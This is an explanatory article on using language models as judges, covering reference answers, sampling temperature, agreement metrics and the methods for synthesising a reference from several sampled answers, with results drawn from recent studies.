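# Grading AI Answers Against a Reference Synthesised from Several Samples

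## Judges, reference answers and sampling temperature

A large language model is a program that continues a text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. It can answer questions, and it can also grade answers when given the question, the answer and marking instructions. A model used for grading is called a judge, and the practice is usually called "LLM-as-a-judge". Developers use judges to compare models and to supply the reward when they train a model further, partly because human graders are slow and expensive, and partly because older automatic measures are badly suited to open-ended text. For example, BLEU, a long-standing measure from machine translation, counts the word sequences that an answer shares with a reference text, so a correct answer in different words can score poorly.

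Grading should be easier when the judge has a good answer to compare against, but for many questions nobody has written one. One workaround is to sample several answers from a model, have a model combine them into a new answer, and grade against that. A high grade might then mean that the graded answer is correct, that it is good, or only that it resembles what the sampled model tends to produce. This depends on how the judge works, where the reference comes from and how much of the outcome is luck.

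### What a judge receives and returns

*JudgeStealer* (2026), a paper on extracting one model's judging abilities into another, lists the usual contents of a judge's prompt: the question, one or more answers to grade (the candidate answers), the criteria, and optional context such as a reference answer. The judge outputs a score, a preference or a ranking, with or without an explanation. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?*, split this process into two steps. The model generates a text judgment from the prompt, and the score is then extracted from that text. A grade of 4 out of 5 is therefore a token the model generated like any other, and whatever influences the choice of tokens can influence the grade.

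The simplest task for a judge is pointwise grading, which means scoring one answer by itself, often on a scale from 1 to 5 or 1 to 10, sometimes with a plain yes or no. In pairwise grading, the judge receives two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. In listwise grading, it ranks a whole set of answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), an early systematic study of judges, describes the trade-off between pointwise and pairwise grading. The number of pairs grows quickly, from 45 for ten models to 4,950 for a hundred. Pointwise grading needs fewer judgments, but it may miss a subtle difference between two answers, and its scores are likely to change more than pairwise results do when someone swaps the judge for another model.

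A judge can grade with or without a reference, whether it scores one answer or compares two. In reference-free grading, the prompt contains only the question and the candidate answer or answers, so the judge has to rely on its own knowledge. In reference-based grading, the prompt also includes an answer that serves as the standard.

A judge can be told to use a reference in different ways. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes two pairwise prompts that do this. In the first, the judge decides which answer follows the instruction better, and can use the reference to check facts and as an example of a successful response. In the second, the judge acts mainly as a matcher of meaning and style and chooses whichever answer is more similar to the reference. A judge following the first prompt could in principle prefer an answer that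 departs from the reference for a good reason, while a judge following the second should penalise the departure itself.

### Four sources of a reference

A person can write or check the reference. The HREF benchmark, for example, supplies human-written responses to its instructions as references. The main advantage of a human reference is that it can contain knowledge the models lack. But it is expensive, it can be wrong, and even a good one may look nothing like many other good answers.

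A stronger model can write the references instead of a person. Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, write references for eleven less capable judges. This only works if a stronger model exists, so it doesn't help someone who wants to grade the strongest model available.

The judge can also answer the question itself first, then grade with that answer in its prompt as the reference. This needs no second model, and it may focus the judge on the problem before the candidate answer can mislead it. But any mistake in the judge's own answer becomes part of the standard it grades against.

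A synthesised reference is a new answer that a model writes by combining several others. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), which describes a website where people vote between the answers of anonymous models, includes an early example in an appendix. GPT-4-Turbo received a user's prompt and three answers, from GPT-4-Turbo itself, an older GPT-4 and Claude-1, and wrote a new answer. It then judged pairs of other answers, with its own answer in the prompt as the reference. Using one model to supply source material, write the reference and judge the answers requires fewer models, but it leaves few points where anything outside that model could correct its errors.

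### The procedure from sampling to grade

Take the question "Which planet has the most known moons?" and suppose that nobody has supplied an answer key.

1. **Sample.** A model receives the question several times, say eight, and produces eight sampled answers. Some may name Saturn and some Jupiter, with different reasons and different counts.
2. **Combine.** A model in the role of synthesiser receives the eight answers with an instruction to reconcile them, and writes one new answer. This is the synthesised reference. A majority vote would instead pick the most common of the existing answers, whereas a synthesiser can write something that none of the eight contains.
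3. **Compare.** The judge receives the candidate answer and the reference and works out how they relate.
4. **Grade.** A rule turns the comparison into a number or a label.

*Compute as Teacher* (Jayalath, Goel and colleagues, 2025) uses this procedure to train models and calls the synthesised reference a pseudo-reference. The sampled answers are also the candidates. The model produces a group of answers, a frozen copy of the original model combines them into the pseudo-reference, and each answer in the group earns a reward according to how well it fits the pseudo-reference. For mathematics, comparing and grading are almost one step, since a program checks whether the two final answers are the same and awards 1 or 0. A match verdict is a judge's yes-or-no decision about whether an answer agrees with the reference.

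Health advice has no final answer to match, so Jayalath and colleagues have the frozen model derive a checklist of yes-or-no criteria from the reference. In their example, a user asks about managing mildly raised blood pressure, and the reference recommends dietary changes, exercise and a medical follow-up. The checklist's five criteria include whether an answer suggests lifestyle changes, recommends seeing a healthcare provider and avoids a definitive diagnosis. An answer that meets four of the five scores 0.8.

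Chance affects this procedure at three steps. The sampled answers are random draws, so another eight might divide differently between Saturn and Jupiter. The synthesiser might write a different reference from the same eight answers, and if a model then writes a checklist from the reference, that checklist could vary too. The judge may also give a different verdict on the same pair of texts. Rerunning only the judge shows only the judge's variation, because every repeat uses the same reference, so averaging many verdicts doesn't correct for a reference that happened to be poor.

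### Next-token sampling and temperature

This randomness ordinarily comes from how a language model picks each token. At each step, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities. The program then draws a token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, compares the draw to rolling a die, though here the outcomes have unequal probabilities that change after each draw.

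Temperature is a number, T, that divides every score before the conversion. If token i has score zᵢ, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum in the denominator runs over all tokens j. With only three possible tokens, and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities come out as follows.

| Temperature | Score 2 | Score 1 | Score 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T = 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
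| T = 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| T = 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

(Rounding makes two of the rows add up to 1.01.) Temperature changes the ratio between the probabilities of neighbouring tokens, which here is exp(1/T), but not the order of the tokens. The best token is about 7.4 times as likely as the second at T = 0.5, 2.7 times at T = 1 and 1.6 times at T = 2. As T grows without limit, all tokens, including absurd ones, approach equal probability.

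Small differences at each step add up over a sentence. If a model made ten choices in a row with these same scores, it would pick the top token every time in about 24% of runs at T = 0.5, under 2% at T = 1 and about 0.1% at T = 2. So at moderate temperatures, two long answers to the same question will hardly ever be identical word for word. They may still have the same meaning, as "Saturn has the most" and "The answer is Saturn" do.

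As T approaches 0, the probability of the top token approaches 1. At exactly 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software takes the most probable token every time, which is called greedy decoding. Picking the most probable token at each step does not always produce the most probable text overall. Greedy decoding is deterministic in theory. Jurafsky and Martin note that the same model with the same context will always produce exactly the same string. In practice, repeated runs at temperature 0 can differ, because tiny numerical differences in the computation can change which token ranks first when the top probabilities are close.

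Sampling and judging call for different temperatures. Greedy decoding is of little use for drawing the sampled answers, since it would give the synthesiser eight near-identical copies with nothing to reconcile. A low temperature looks attractive for the judge, because the same answer should get the same grade. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) gives common settings of 0 for code and mathematics, 0.7 for factual tasks and 1.0 to 1.2 for creative writing. These are rules of thumb for producing text and do not necessarily apply to grading it.

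### Measuring whether a judge agrees with people

Checking a judge usually means having people grade some of the same answers. The share of answers on which the judge and the people agree makes the judge look better than it is. Suppose a person has sorted 100 answers into 80 good and 20 bad, and a judge accepts 76 of the good ones and 12 of the bad ones. The two agree on 84 answers, the 76 that both accept and the 8 that both reject, which is only 4 more than if the judge had accepted everything.

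Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by chance. It is (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if both graders kept their overall acceptance rates but decided independently. In the example, the judge accepts 88% of answers and the person accepts 80%. By chance, both would accept 0.88 × 0.80 = 0.704 of the answers and both would reject 0.12 × 0.20 = 0.024, so pₑ is 0.728. Kappa is then (0.84 − 0.728) / (1 − 0.728), or about 0.41. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance, which is the result for the judge that accepts everything.

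Balanced accuracy is the average of the judge's accuracy on good answers and its accuracy on bad ones, here (0.95 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.675, where 0.5 is chance. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, prefer it to kappa for choosing a judge. They want to measure accuracy against labels known to be right, whereas kappa measures consistency between the judge and a person treated as another grader. Kappa also shifts with the proportion of good answers in the test set. They show, too, that a mediocre judge understates the difference between models. The reported difference is the true one multiplied by the difference between the judge's acceptance rates on good and bad answers. In the example that factor is 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35, so if one model gives 20 percentage points more good answers than another, the judge will report a gap of about 7 points. Their argument depends on the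 labels being right. Where competent people disagree about what a good answer is, kappa is the more cautious choice because it doesn't treat one person's labels as the truth.

Scores on a scale need another measure, rank correlation, which shows how closely the judge's ordering of answers matches people's, regardless of the scores themselves. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) uses two common versions. Spearman's replaces the scores with ranks and correlates those, while Kendall's compares the number of pairs of answers that the judge and people put in the same order with the number they put in the opposite order. A judge that scores every answer exactly two points higher than people do has a perfect rank correlation. The extra two points don't matter when the aim is to pick the best answer, but they do if a score of 7 counts as a pass.

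### Repeatability and validity

A judge is repeatable if it gives the same answer the same grade each time, and valid if the grade is right. One measure of repeatability is the flip rate, the share of repeated identical gradings that differ from the most common verdict. A judge that passes an answer seven times in ten and fails it three times has a flip rate of 0.3. Measuring the flip rate takes no human labels or knowledge of the subject, which may tempt people to conclude more from it than it supports. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) call repeatability necessary but insufficient. Their counterexample is a judge that always prefers whichever answer comes first in the prompt, which is perfectly repeatable even though its verdicts have nothing to do with the answers.

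Lowering the sampling temperature can make a judge more consistent without making it more accurate. Suppose a judge's verdict is a single token, and the score for "yes" is 1 higher than the score for "no". The judge then answers "no" in about 27% of runs at T = 1, but in fewer than 1% at T = 0.2. It looks far more certain at the lower temperature, although the underlying scores are the same and it has no more information about the answer. If "no" is the right verdict, lowering the temperature makes the judge wrong more often.

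A reference can similarly make a judge more consistent by giving it a fixed answer to match. Saturn currently has the most known moons, but many older texts list Jupiter as having the most. If six of the eight sampled answers are Jupiter and the synthesiser uses that answer, a judge told to match the reference will fail the correct answer, Saturn, probably on every run. A fresh set of eight samples is unlikely to help if the model usually answers Jupiter.

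## When a reference answer helps a judge and when it misleads one

A wrong reference makes a judge fail correct answers, as in the Saturn example. In most experiments, correct references improve grading, most of all on questions the judge could not have answered by itself. But there is some evidence, from fewer experiments, that a correct reference can mislead a judge when a question has many acceptable answers.

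### The judge's own knowledge as the limit

In 2023, while building MT-Bench, a set of two-part questions for chat models, Zheng and colleagues found that their judge, GPT-4, often misgraded answers to simple maths problems. The wrong answers in its prompt misled it, even on problems it could solve when asked directly. With the default prompt, it failed in 14 of 20 test cases. When it first solved each problem separately and then graded with its own solution as the reference, it failed in 3 of 20.

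That remedy only works for problems the judge can solve. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) hypothesises that a judge without a reference can rely only on its own ability to answer, so it must in effect solve the question again to grade it. Suppose a question has k possible answers. The judge finds the right one with probability c, spreads its mistakes evenly over the other k − 1, and accepts a candidate answer only if it matches its own. If its mistakes are also independent of the candidate's, it accepts a correct answer with probability c and a wrong one with probability (1 − c) / (k − 1). For a four-option question and c = 0.7, those probabilities are 0.7 and 0.1, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.8. At c = 0.25, the accuracy of random guessing, both probabilities are 0.25 and the verdict carries no information.

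Real judges seem more lenient than a judge that accepts only its own answer. Such a judge would hardly ever pass a wrong answer to a free-text question, because so many answers are possible. In *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, Kranti and Vajjala (2026) found that judges without a reference gave too much credit to incorrect answers in three languages. Adding the reference flipped 85% of the verdicts in the most extreme setting, and where people had graded a subset of the answers, the changes generally agreed with them. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found similar leniency when twelve judges scored answers on a scale. Their ratings bunched near the top, probably because most answers look good in isolation. A judge that doesn't know the answer may be relying on whether the candidate answer sounds plausible.

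### References written by experts

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tests the judge's knowledge most directly. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with worked answers, spending about an hour on each question. The researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench and had to rewrite many of the GPT-4 reference solutions, because 15 of the 40 had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three people graded each of the 1,200 answers. Five of the six models then served as judges, so the researchers could separate the questions each judge had itself answered correctly from those it had got wrong.

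The figures below are Cohen's kappa between GPT-4o and the human graders when GPT-4o had to pick the correct one of two answers.

| Reference in the prompt | Questions GPT-4o had answered correctly | Questions GPT-4o had answered wrongly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o's own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| Human reference | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Human references restored most of the agreement on the questions the judge had got wrong. This suggests that the judge had mainly lacked the answer, not that those questions were simply harder to grade. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) had already reported that models could judge accurately with a reference even when they had failed the question. Krumdick and colleagues also found that a small model such as Qwen 2.5 7B could judge better with human references than GPT-4o could without them.

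They then changed the references. Some they edited so that the style stayed the same but the final answer was wrong, and others they swapped for references to unrelated questions. On the questions that GPT-4o could answer, kappa across the five judges was 0.69 with human references and 0.61 with GPT-4o answers that people had verified. It was 0.46 with no reference, 0.50 with an unrelated one and only 0.21 with a wrong one. An unrelated reference therefore did little harm, while a subtly wrong one was much worse than nothing, mostly because judges failed correct answers that contradicted it. (Occasionally a judge overruled the wrong reference, and Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, study such conflicts between a judge's knowledge and its reference.)

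The small difference between 0.69 and 0.61 suggests that whether a reference is correct matters more than whether a person wrote it. Krumdick and colleagues conclude that a person should at least check a model-written reference, but synthesising a reference doesn't include that check by default.

These agreement figures probably make the human references look somewhat better than they are. The financial professionals could see the human references while grading, so they and the judge applied the same standard, and an error in a reference could have misled both.

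### Matching is usually easier than checking

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) explain in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* that a reference makes so much difference because the judge only has to decide whether the answer and the reference mean the same thing, rather than whether the answer belongs to the set of all correct answers to the question.

On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems whose final answers a program can check, DeepSeek V3 (671 billion parameters) reached an agreement of 0.72 with the program when it judged without a reference, and 0.98 when it matched answers to one. These scores are Scott's π, a measure closely related to kappa. A Qwen3 model with only 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97 as a matcher. The same pattern held on questions from two harder benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, where small matchers agreed with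 human graders about as well as the humans agreed with each other. When the strongest judges worked without a reference, more than 80% of their errors were passing answers that people had failed.

However, Chandak and colleagues kept only the questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond that two annotators considered specific enough to have a unique answer, which removed more than half. They say that their results do not apply to questions with several correct answers. Matching an answer to a reference also isn't always easier than checking it directly. If a question asks for any network that contains a loop, a judge can easily look for a loop in the answer. Working out whether the answer and the reference are the same network drawn differently can be much harder, and it is unnecessary, since any network with a loop is correct.

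More capable judges still benefit from a correct answer. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 4,530 answers to questions about perovskite solar cells. A program had computed the correct answers from 45,441 records of experimental devices. Opus's kappa was 0.982 when it saw the correct answer and 0.557 when it saw only the question and the candidate answer. Without the correct answers, two smaller Qwen3 judges had kappas of about 0.1, and both ranked the worst of six systems first. That system answered from memory and was right 4.2% of the time.

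Supporting documents were no substitute for the reference answer here. When Opus was given the passages that each system had retrieved, its kappa rose only to 0.576, since eight passages can hardly establish, say, the median efficiency of hundreds of devices. Such questions are close to a worst case for an unaided judge, because models are unlikely to have memorised the statistics. The gap should be smaller on questions that a model can answer from general knowledge.

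### References written by a stronger model

Shi and colleagues tested eleven judges with references written by GPT-4o, which is closer to the case of a synthesised reference because a model writes that too. The judges compared pairs of answers from five datasets in which people had marked the better answer. They agreed with people on 72.3% of the pairs when given a standard prompt without a reference, and on 79.1% when given GPT-4o's references and detailed instructions on how to use them.

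The instructions account for much of this gain. When the researchers put the same references into an older prompt that said little about how to use them, accuracy was 74.0%, barely above the 73.7% they achieved with their own best prompt without references.

References helped weak judges far more than strong ones. Llama 3 8B improved from 60.1% to 77.5%, but Llama 3.1 70B only from 85.2% to 85.9%. GPT-4o hardly benefited from references it had written, scoring 87.6% with them and 86.9% without. These results fit the idea that a reference helps mainly when its author knows something the judge doesn't. Human editing supplied some of that knowledge. On a deliberately tricky dataset, GPT-4o's accuracy was 86.8% with its own references and 88.4% after people had corrected them.

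One of their results fits this explanation less well. References from Tulu 2 7B raised the accuracy of a much stronger judge, Llama 3.1 70B, from 80.3% to 83.4%. These references can hardly have added much knowledge. Perhaps they helped by showing what a direct response to the instruction looks like, or by making the judge compare the two answers more carefully.

Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, tested decision models, a newer kind of judge that returns probabilities for a set of possible verdicts without writing any text. GPT-5.6 wrote one short reference per prompt, and the decision models judged whether each answer's conclusion agreed with it. On JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is objectively correct, eleven of the fourteen models scored 90% to 93% with the reference, up from 69% to 85% without it. This was roughly level with the 93.1% that GPT-5.6 scored when it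 judged the answers itself with extended reasoning.

On RewardBench 2, however, which also covers areas like safety and following precise instructions, the four strongest decision models did worse with the reference than without it. The best of them fell from 87.0% to 81.8%. The grading method also changed, from choosing the best of four answers without the reference to checking each answer for agreement with it. Still, checking whether an answer's conclusion agrees with the reference makes little sense if the task doesn't call for a particular conclusion.

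### A correct reference that does harm

News summaries provide the clearest case of a correct reference misleading a judge. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) used FRANK, a dataset of machine-written summaries in which people have labelled each sentence as faithful to the original article or not. FRANK also includes a human-written summary of every article, which served as the reference. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had to find the errors in 632 sentences, about half of which contained one. The experiment varied only the material that accompanied the machine-written summary.

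| Shown with the summary | Errors found | Correct sentences flagged | Balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 0.565 |
| Reference | about 95% | 85% | 0.552 |
| Article | 84% | 31% | 0.769 |
| Article and reference | 93% | 70% | 0.618 |

With nothing to compare against, the judge flagged nearly every sentence. Giving it the article made it much better at telling correct sentences from incorrect ones, mainly because it flagged far fewer correct ones. Giving it only the reference was no better than giving it nothing (the difference between 80% and 85% may be noise). Surprisingly, adding a correct summary to the article (last row) more than doubled the share of correct sentences that the judge flagged, from 31% to 70%, and removed most of the benefit of having the article.

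Kumar and colleagues propose that a reference can mislead a judge of summaries because a summary has to leave out most of the article, and two good summaries will often leave out different things. Suppose an article reports that a warehouse burned down, that two people were injured and that the police closed a road. The reference mentions the fire and the injuries, while a candidate summary mentions the fire and the road closure. The judge marks the closure as an error because it isn't in the reference, even though it is true.

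The judge also went wrong when it had the article, which did mention the road. The researchers suggest that it relied on comparing the two short summaries because this is easier than searching a long article for a supporting passage. That is their interpretation; their measurements show only that the judge with both texts behaved more like the judge with the reference alone than like the judge with the article alone.

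Chance variation in the judge's verdicts probably doesn't explain the result. In two further runs, balanced accuracy was 0.555 and 0.551 with the reference alone, and 0.619 and 0.627 with both texts. But the harm has so far appeared with only one judge on one dataset. The authors, who work at a company called Hosho, recorded their predictions before running the conditions with a reference, but in a private repository that outsiders cannot check. The prompt also stayed the same apart from the material supplied. Telling the judge that the reference was only one acceptable summary might have helped, given how much the instructions mattered in Shi and colleagues' experiments.

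References can even help with summaries. On one of Shi and colleagues' five datasets, which consists of summaries written to specific instructions, references from GPT-4o raised the judges' accuracy from 71.0% to 74.5%. But the judges were choosing the better of two summaries, not accepting or rejecting each sentence. If both summaries contain true details that the reference lacks, the unfair penalties may roughly cancel out, which can't happen when a judge scores one summary by itself.

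Kumar and colleagues also ran the comparison on questions with a single correct answer, using HaluEval QA, a benchmark that pairs each correct answer with a made-up one. The judge's balanced accuracy was 0.645 with only the question and the answer, 0.852 with the background text that contains the answer, and 0.919 with the reference. Adding the reference to the background text improved the result by another 0.051, whereas it had made the result worse on the news summaries. This was an exploratory run, although two repeats gave almost the same figures. Part of the reference's advantage comes from the benchmark's design, because correct answers repeat the reference and are therefore easy to accept. Detecting made-up answers is a fairer test, and the judge did only slightly better on it with the reference (88%) than with the background text (85%).

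In a further run on HaluEval QA, a judge without any background text flagged 54% of correct answers when it saw the question, but only 20% when it saw the answer alone. Seeing the question may have led the judge to solve it again and treat its own wrong answer as a reference. The two prompts also differed in wording, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

### The only right answer or one of many

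Kumar and colleagues conclude that a reference helps when it gives the only acceptable answer and harms when it gives one of many. This is because an answer that means the same as a correct reference must also be correct, but a mismatch is evidence of an error only if there are no other correct answers.

The instruction "Name a prime number between 10 and 20" has four correct answers: 11, 13, 17 and 19. If the reference is 13, a judge that accepts only answers matching the reference will never accept a wrong one. But if the correct answers it grades are spread evenly over the four primes, it will reject three quarters of them, so its balanced accuracy is (0.25 + 1) / 2 = 0.625. This happens even though the reference is correct, and a better matcher would not help.

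For such questions, Chandak and colleagues recommend supplying several references. That works when the list can be complete, as it can for the primes. The evidence is less encouraging for open-ended tasks. When Shi and colleagues showed a judge three references at once, their two prompts reached 76.2% and 74.8% accuracy on four datasets, compared with 78.2% for their best prompt with a single reference. Judging separately against different references and taking a majority vote raised accuracy slightly, to 78.9%, but required several times as much judging.

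### A date, a burn and a poem

The distinction is easy to apply to some questions and awkward for others, even when the answer is a date. *Judging the Judges* (2024) instructs human graders to mark "December" wrong if the reference is "December 20", but to accept "December 20, in Paris" as long as the extra detail is not wrong. Rules like these should make matching against a date reliable if the question has only one correct date. But when Neil Armstrong first stepped onto the Moon, it was the evening of 20 July 1969 in Houston and already 21 July in London. If the reference gave only one of these dates, a judge following it would mark the other wrong, even though both are correct. The fault is in the question, which should have named a time zone. Chandak and colleagues had their annotators look for this sort of ambiguity.

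Medical advice is partly fixed and partly open. Suppose someone asks how to treat a minor burn from a hot pan, and the reference says only to cool it under running water for twenty minutes and cover it loosely. One answer adds sound advice, to take off any rings before the finger swells. Another adds harmful advice, to soothe the burn with butter. A judge will fail both answers if it treats everything absent from the reference as an error, and pass both if it ignores whatever the reference doesn't mention. To tell them apart, it needs medical knowledge, either its own or from another source in the prompt. Even the twenty minutes is not entirely fixed, since some first-aid guidance says ten.

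So when an answer gives advice, a claim that contradicts the reference deserves attention, but a claim's absence from the reference proves very little. One way to address this is to have experts write the grading criteria. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), which evaluates an AI dental hygiene coach, notes that health applications already score model answers this way.

For a poem, a reference adds almost no requirements to those in the request. If the request is for four lines about autumn, the judge can check the length and subject without a reference. The judge has no reason to mark down a poem about fog because the reference poem is about falling leaves, and telling the judge to prefer whichever poem is more similar to the reference would reward imitation.

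A reference might still help a judge by showing how good a poem can be. Shi and colleagues trained two models with reference-guided judges and compared the results with training by reference-free judges. References gave both models a substantial advantage in coding and maths. On creative tasks, the advantage was still considerable for Llama 3 8B but smaller for Qwen 2.5 7B, a difference they attribute to Qwen's lighter earlier training. Other language models graded these final comparisons, so it is hard to say how much of the creative advantage human readers would notice.

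## Combining several sampled answers into one reference

A judge needs a single reference, but sampling produces several answers, which may disagree. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes selection, which keeps one of the answers, from fusion, which merges several into one. Synthesis is fusion in which a language model writes the merged answer. The choice of method affects whether the reference's conclusion is correct and how much else the reference contains. This other content matters because a judge may mark down an answer that omits some of it.

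In a hypothetical example, a model answers the question "Who received the first Nobel Prize in Physics?" ten times. Seven answers name Wilhelm Röntgen, two name Hendrik Lorentz and Pieter Zeeman, and one names Henri Becquerel. The seven are right, because Röntgen received the first prize in 1901. Lorentz and Zeeman shared the 1902 prize, and Becquerel won half of the 1903 prize.

### Selecting an existing answer

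A majority vote counts the final answers and keeps the most common one. Röntgen wins with seven votes, and any of the seven answers can serve as the reference. A program has to extract the final answer from each text and recognise when two are the same, or "W. C. Röntgen" and "Wilhelm Röntgen" will split the vote. Majority voting doesn't work for health advice, since ten different texts would get one vote each.

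Voting can work on lists as well as single answers. *BIT.UA at BioASQ 14B* (Ribeiro, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for biomedical questions that at first used a different voting rule for each type of question. For yes-or-no questions, it took the more common answer and counted a tie as "yes". For list questions, it kept an item if enough of the models had named it, by default half. The resulting list could be one that no model had produced, so voting item by item is a simple form of fusion.

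Best-of-n keeps the answer that a judge or a reward model (a model trained to score answers) rates highest. It works for any kind of text, but it is somewhat circular here, because the scorer has to rate the ten answers without a reference, and the reason for wanting a reference was that such ratings are unreliable. A scorer that can't identify the first laureate might well give a higher score to a detailed answer about Lorentz and Zeeman's work on magnetism and light than to a bare "Röntgen".

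Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues (2025) report in *Majority of the Bests* that best-of-n is often nearly perfect with a perfect scorer but gets drastically worse with an imperfect one. They propose resampling the answers many times, picking the highest-scoring one each time, and keeping the final answer picked most often.

In competition maths, the accuracy of the chosen answer depends heavily on both the scorer and the samples. Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority is not always right*, drew eight solutions per problem from Qwen3 1.7B. On AIME24, a set of 30 problems from an American competition, a single solution was right 50.9% of the time, the majority vote 67.9%, and the solution scored highest by a 7-billion-parameter reward model 59.4%. When they turned off the model's extended reasoning, a single solution was right 11.8% of the time. The reward model then beat the vote,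 23.3% to 18.1%, presumably because the right answer was so often in the minority.

Minimum Bayes risk selection needs no separate score for each answer. It keeps the answer that is most similar, on average, to all the others:

y* = the yᵢ that maximises (1 / (n − 1)) Σⱼ≠ᵢ s(yᵢ, yⱼ)

Here y₁ to yₙ are the sampled answers, and s measures how similar two answers are. In decision theory, the risk of a choice is its expected loss. In this setting, the loss is the dissimilarity between the chosen answer and other answers the model might produce, so the other samples can be used to estimate this risk. *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (2024) describes the selected answer as the most central point among the samples.

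*Improving Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding with Multi-Prompt* (2024) points out that the method becomes a majority vote if s is 1 when two final answers are the same and 0 otherwise. Each Röntgen answer then matches six of the nine others and scores 0.67. Each Lorentz and Zeeman answer scores 0.11, and the Becquerel answer scores 0.

A finer measure can also rank the seven Röntgen answers. Suppose four of them give only the name and three add that he discovered X-rays, and that s is 0.8 when two answers name the same person but only one mentions X-rays. A name-only answer scores (3 × 1 + 3 × 0.8) / 9 = 0.60, while an answer with X-rays scores (2 × 1 + 4 × 0.8) / 9 = 0.58. A name-only answer therefore becomes the reference, which has both the usual conclusion and the usual level of detail.

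The similarity measure can be a judge that receives one sample as the candidate answer and another as the reference. Wu, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk*, tried this with Prometheus 2 7B, a judge that can score answers with or without a reference. They drew 30 answers per question from each of five Llama models and evaluated the chosen answers on AlpacaEval 2.0, where another judge compares them with answers from GPT-4. Compared with greedy decoding, minimum Bayes risk selection raised the win rate by 3.6 percentage points on average, while best-of-n selection using the same judge without a reference raised it by 1.7.

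So the judge chose better when it had references, even though these were only other samples from the same model. Part of the gain may come from averaging, because each answer received about thirty scores instead of one. The choice of measure also mattered. When Wu and colleagues measured similarity with embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, the chosen answers were 1.4 points worse than those from greedy decoding. They suspect that embeddings miss finer differences between answers with similar meanings.

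*Learning to Trust the Crowd* (Kallem, 2026) computes the same kind of average over answers from three different models and uses it, along with other features, to train a system to predict which answer to trust. The best version was 8.1 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote. But the training required questions with known answers, which someone who lacks references may not have.

Wu and colleagues' procedure also suggests a way to grade answers without a single reference. A judge could compare the candidate answer with each sampled answer, and the grade would be the average of those judgments. However, eight samples would then take eight judgments per candidate.

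### Writing a new answer

Selecting one of the samples can never produce an answer better than the best of them. *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026) notes this limit for minimum Bayes risk and avoids it, for answers with a definite structure, by computing a new answer from the contents of the samples. This did better than choosing among the sampled texts. Free text has no such structure, so a model has to write the combined answer.

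| Method | What it needs | When it gives no clear result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority vote | Final answers that a program can compare | Every answer is different, or the vote is tied |
| Best-of-n | A scorer that works without a reference | Several answers share the top score |
| Minimum Bayes risk | A similarity measure and at least three answers | Several answers are equally central |
| Synthesis | A model that can reconcile the answers | Never |

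(Minimum Bayes risk needs at least three answers because two answers are equally similar to each other.) Synthesis always gives a result, which is useful but can hide disagreement among the samples. If four samples say Saturn and four say Jupiter, a vote ends in a tie, which shows the disagreement. A synthesiser will probably write a fluent paragraph in favour of one planet, and a judge that receives this paragraph as its reference gets no information about how close the decision was.

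### How Compute as Teacher builds its reference

In Compute as Teacher, Jayalath and colleagues draw eight answers per question from the model in training, and a frozen copy of the original model synthesises them into a single reference. Freezing the copy separates the model that explores new answers from the one that writes the references.

The synthesiser receives the eight answers but not the question. In an early test with Gemma 3 4B on maths problems, including the question changed accuracy by only 0.004. Leaving it out also makes it harder for the synthesiser to ignore the samples and attempt the question itself. Omitting the question probably works because worked solutions repeat most of the problem. If the ten Nobel answers were bare names, the synthesiser would receive only a list of physicists, with nothing to show what the question was.

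For health questions, the synthesiser is prompted to identify common themes, reconcile differences and preserve all the key insights in the responses. The result should be consistent and comprehensive, but not much longer than the originals. For maths, the synthesiser is also prompted to address contradictory insights instead of discarding them. It should first summarise the responses, then give a unified solution that ends with one final answer in a fixed format.

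Neither prompt warns that some of the responses may be wrong, whereas Zhao and colleagues tell their synthesiser that any, all or none of the solutions might be correct. In *Making, not Taking, the Best of N*, Khairi, D'souza and colleagues (2025) found it important to ask the synthesiser to remove the worst parts of the responses as well as keep the best.

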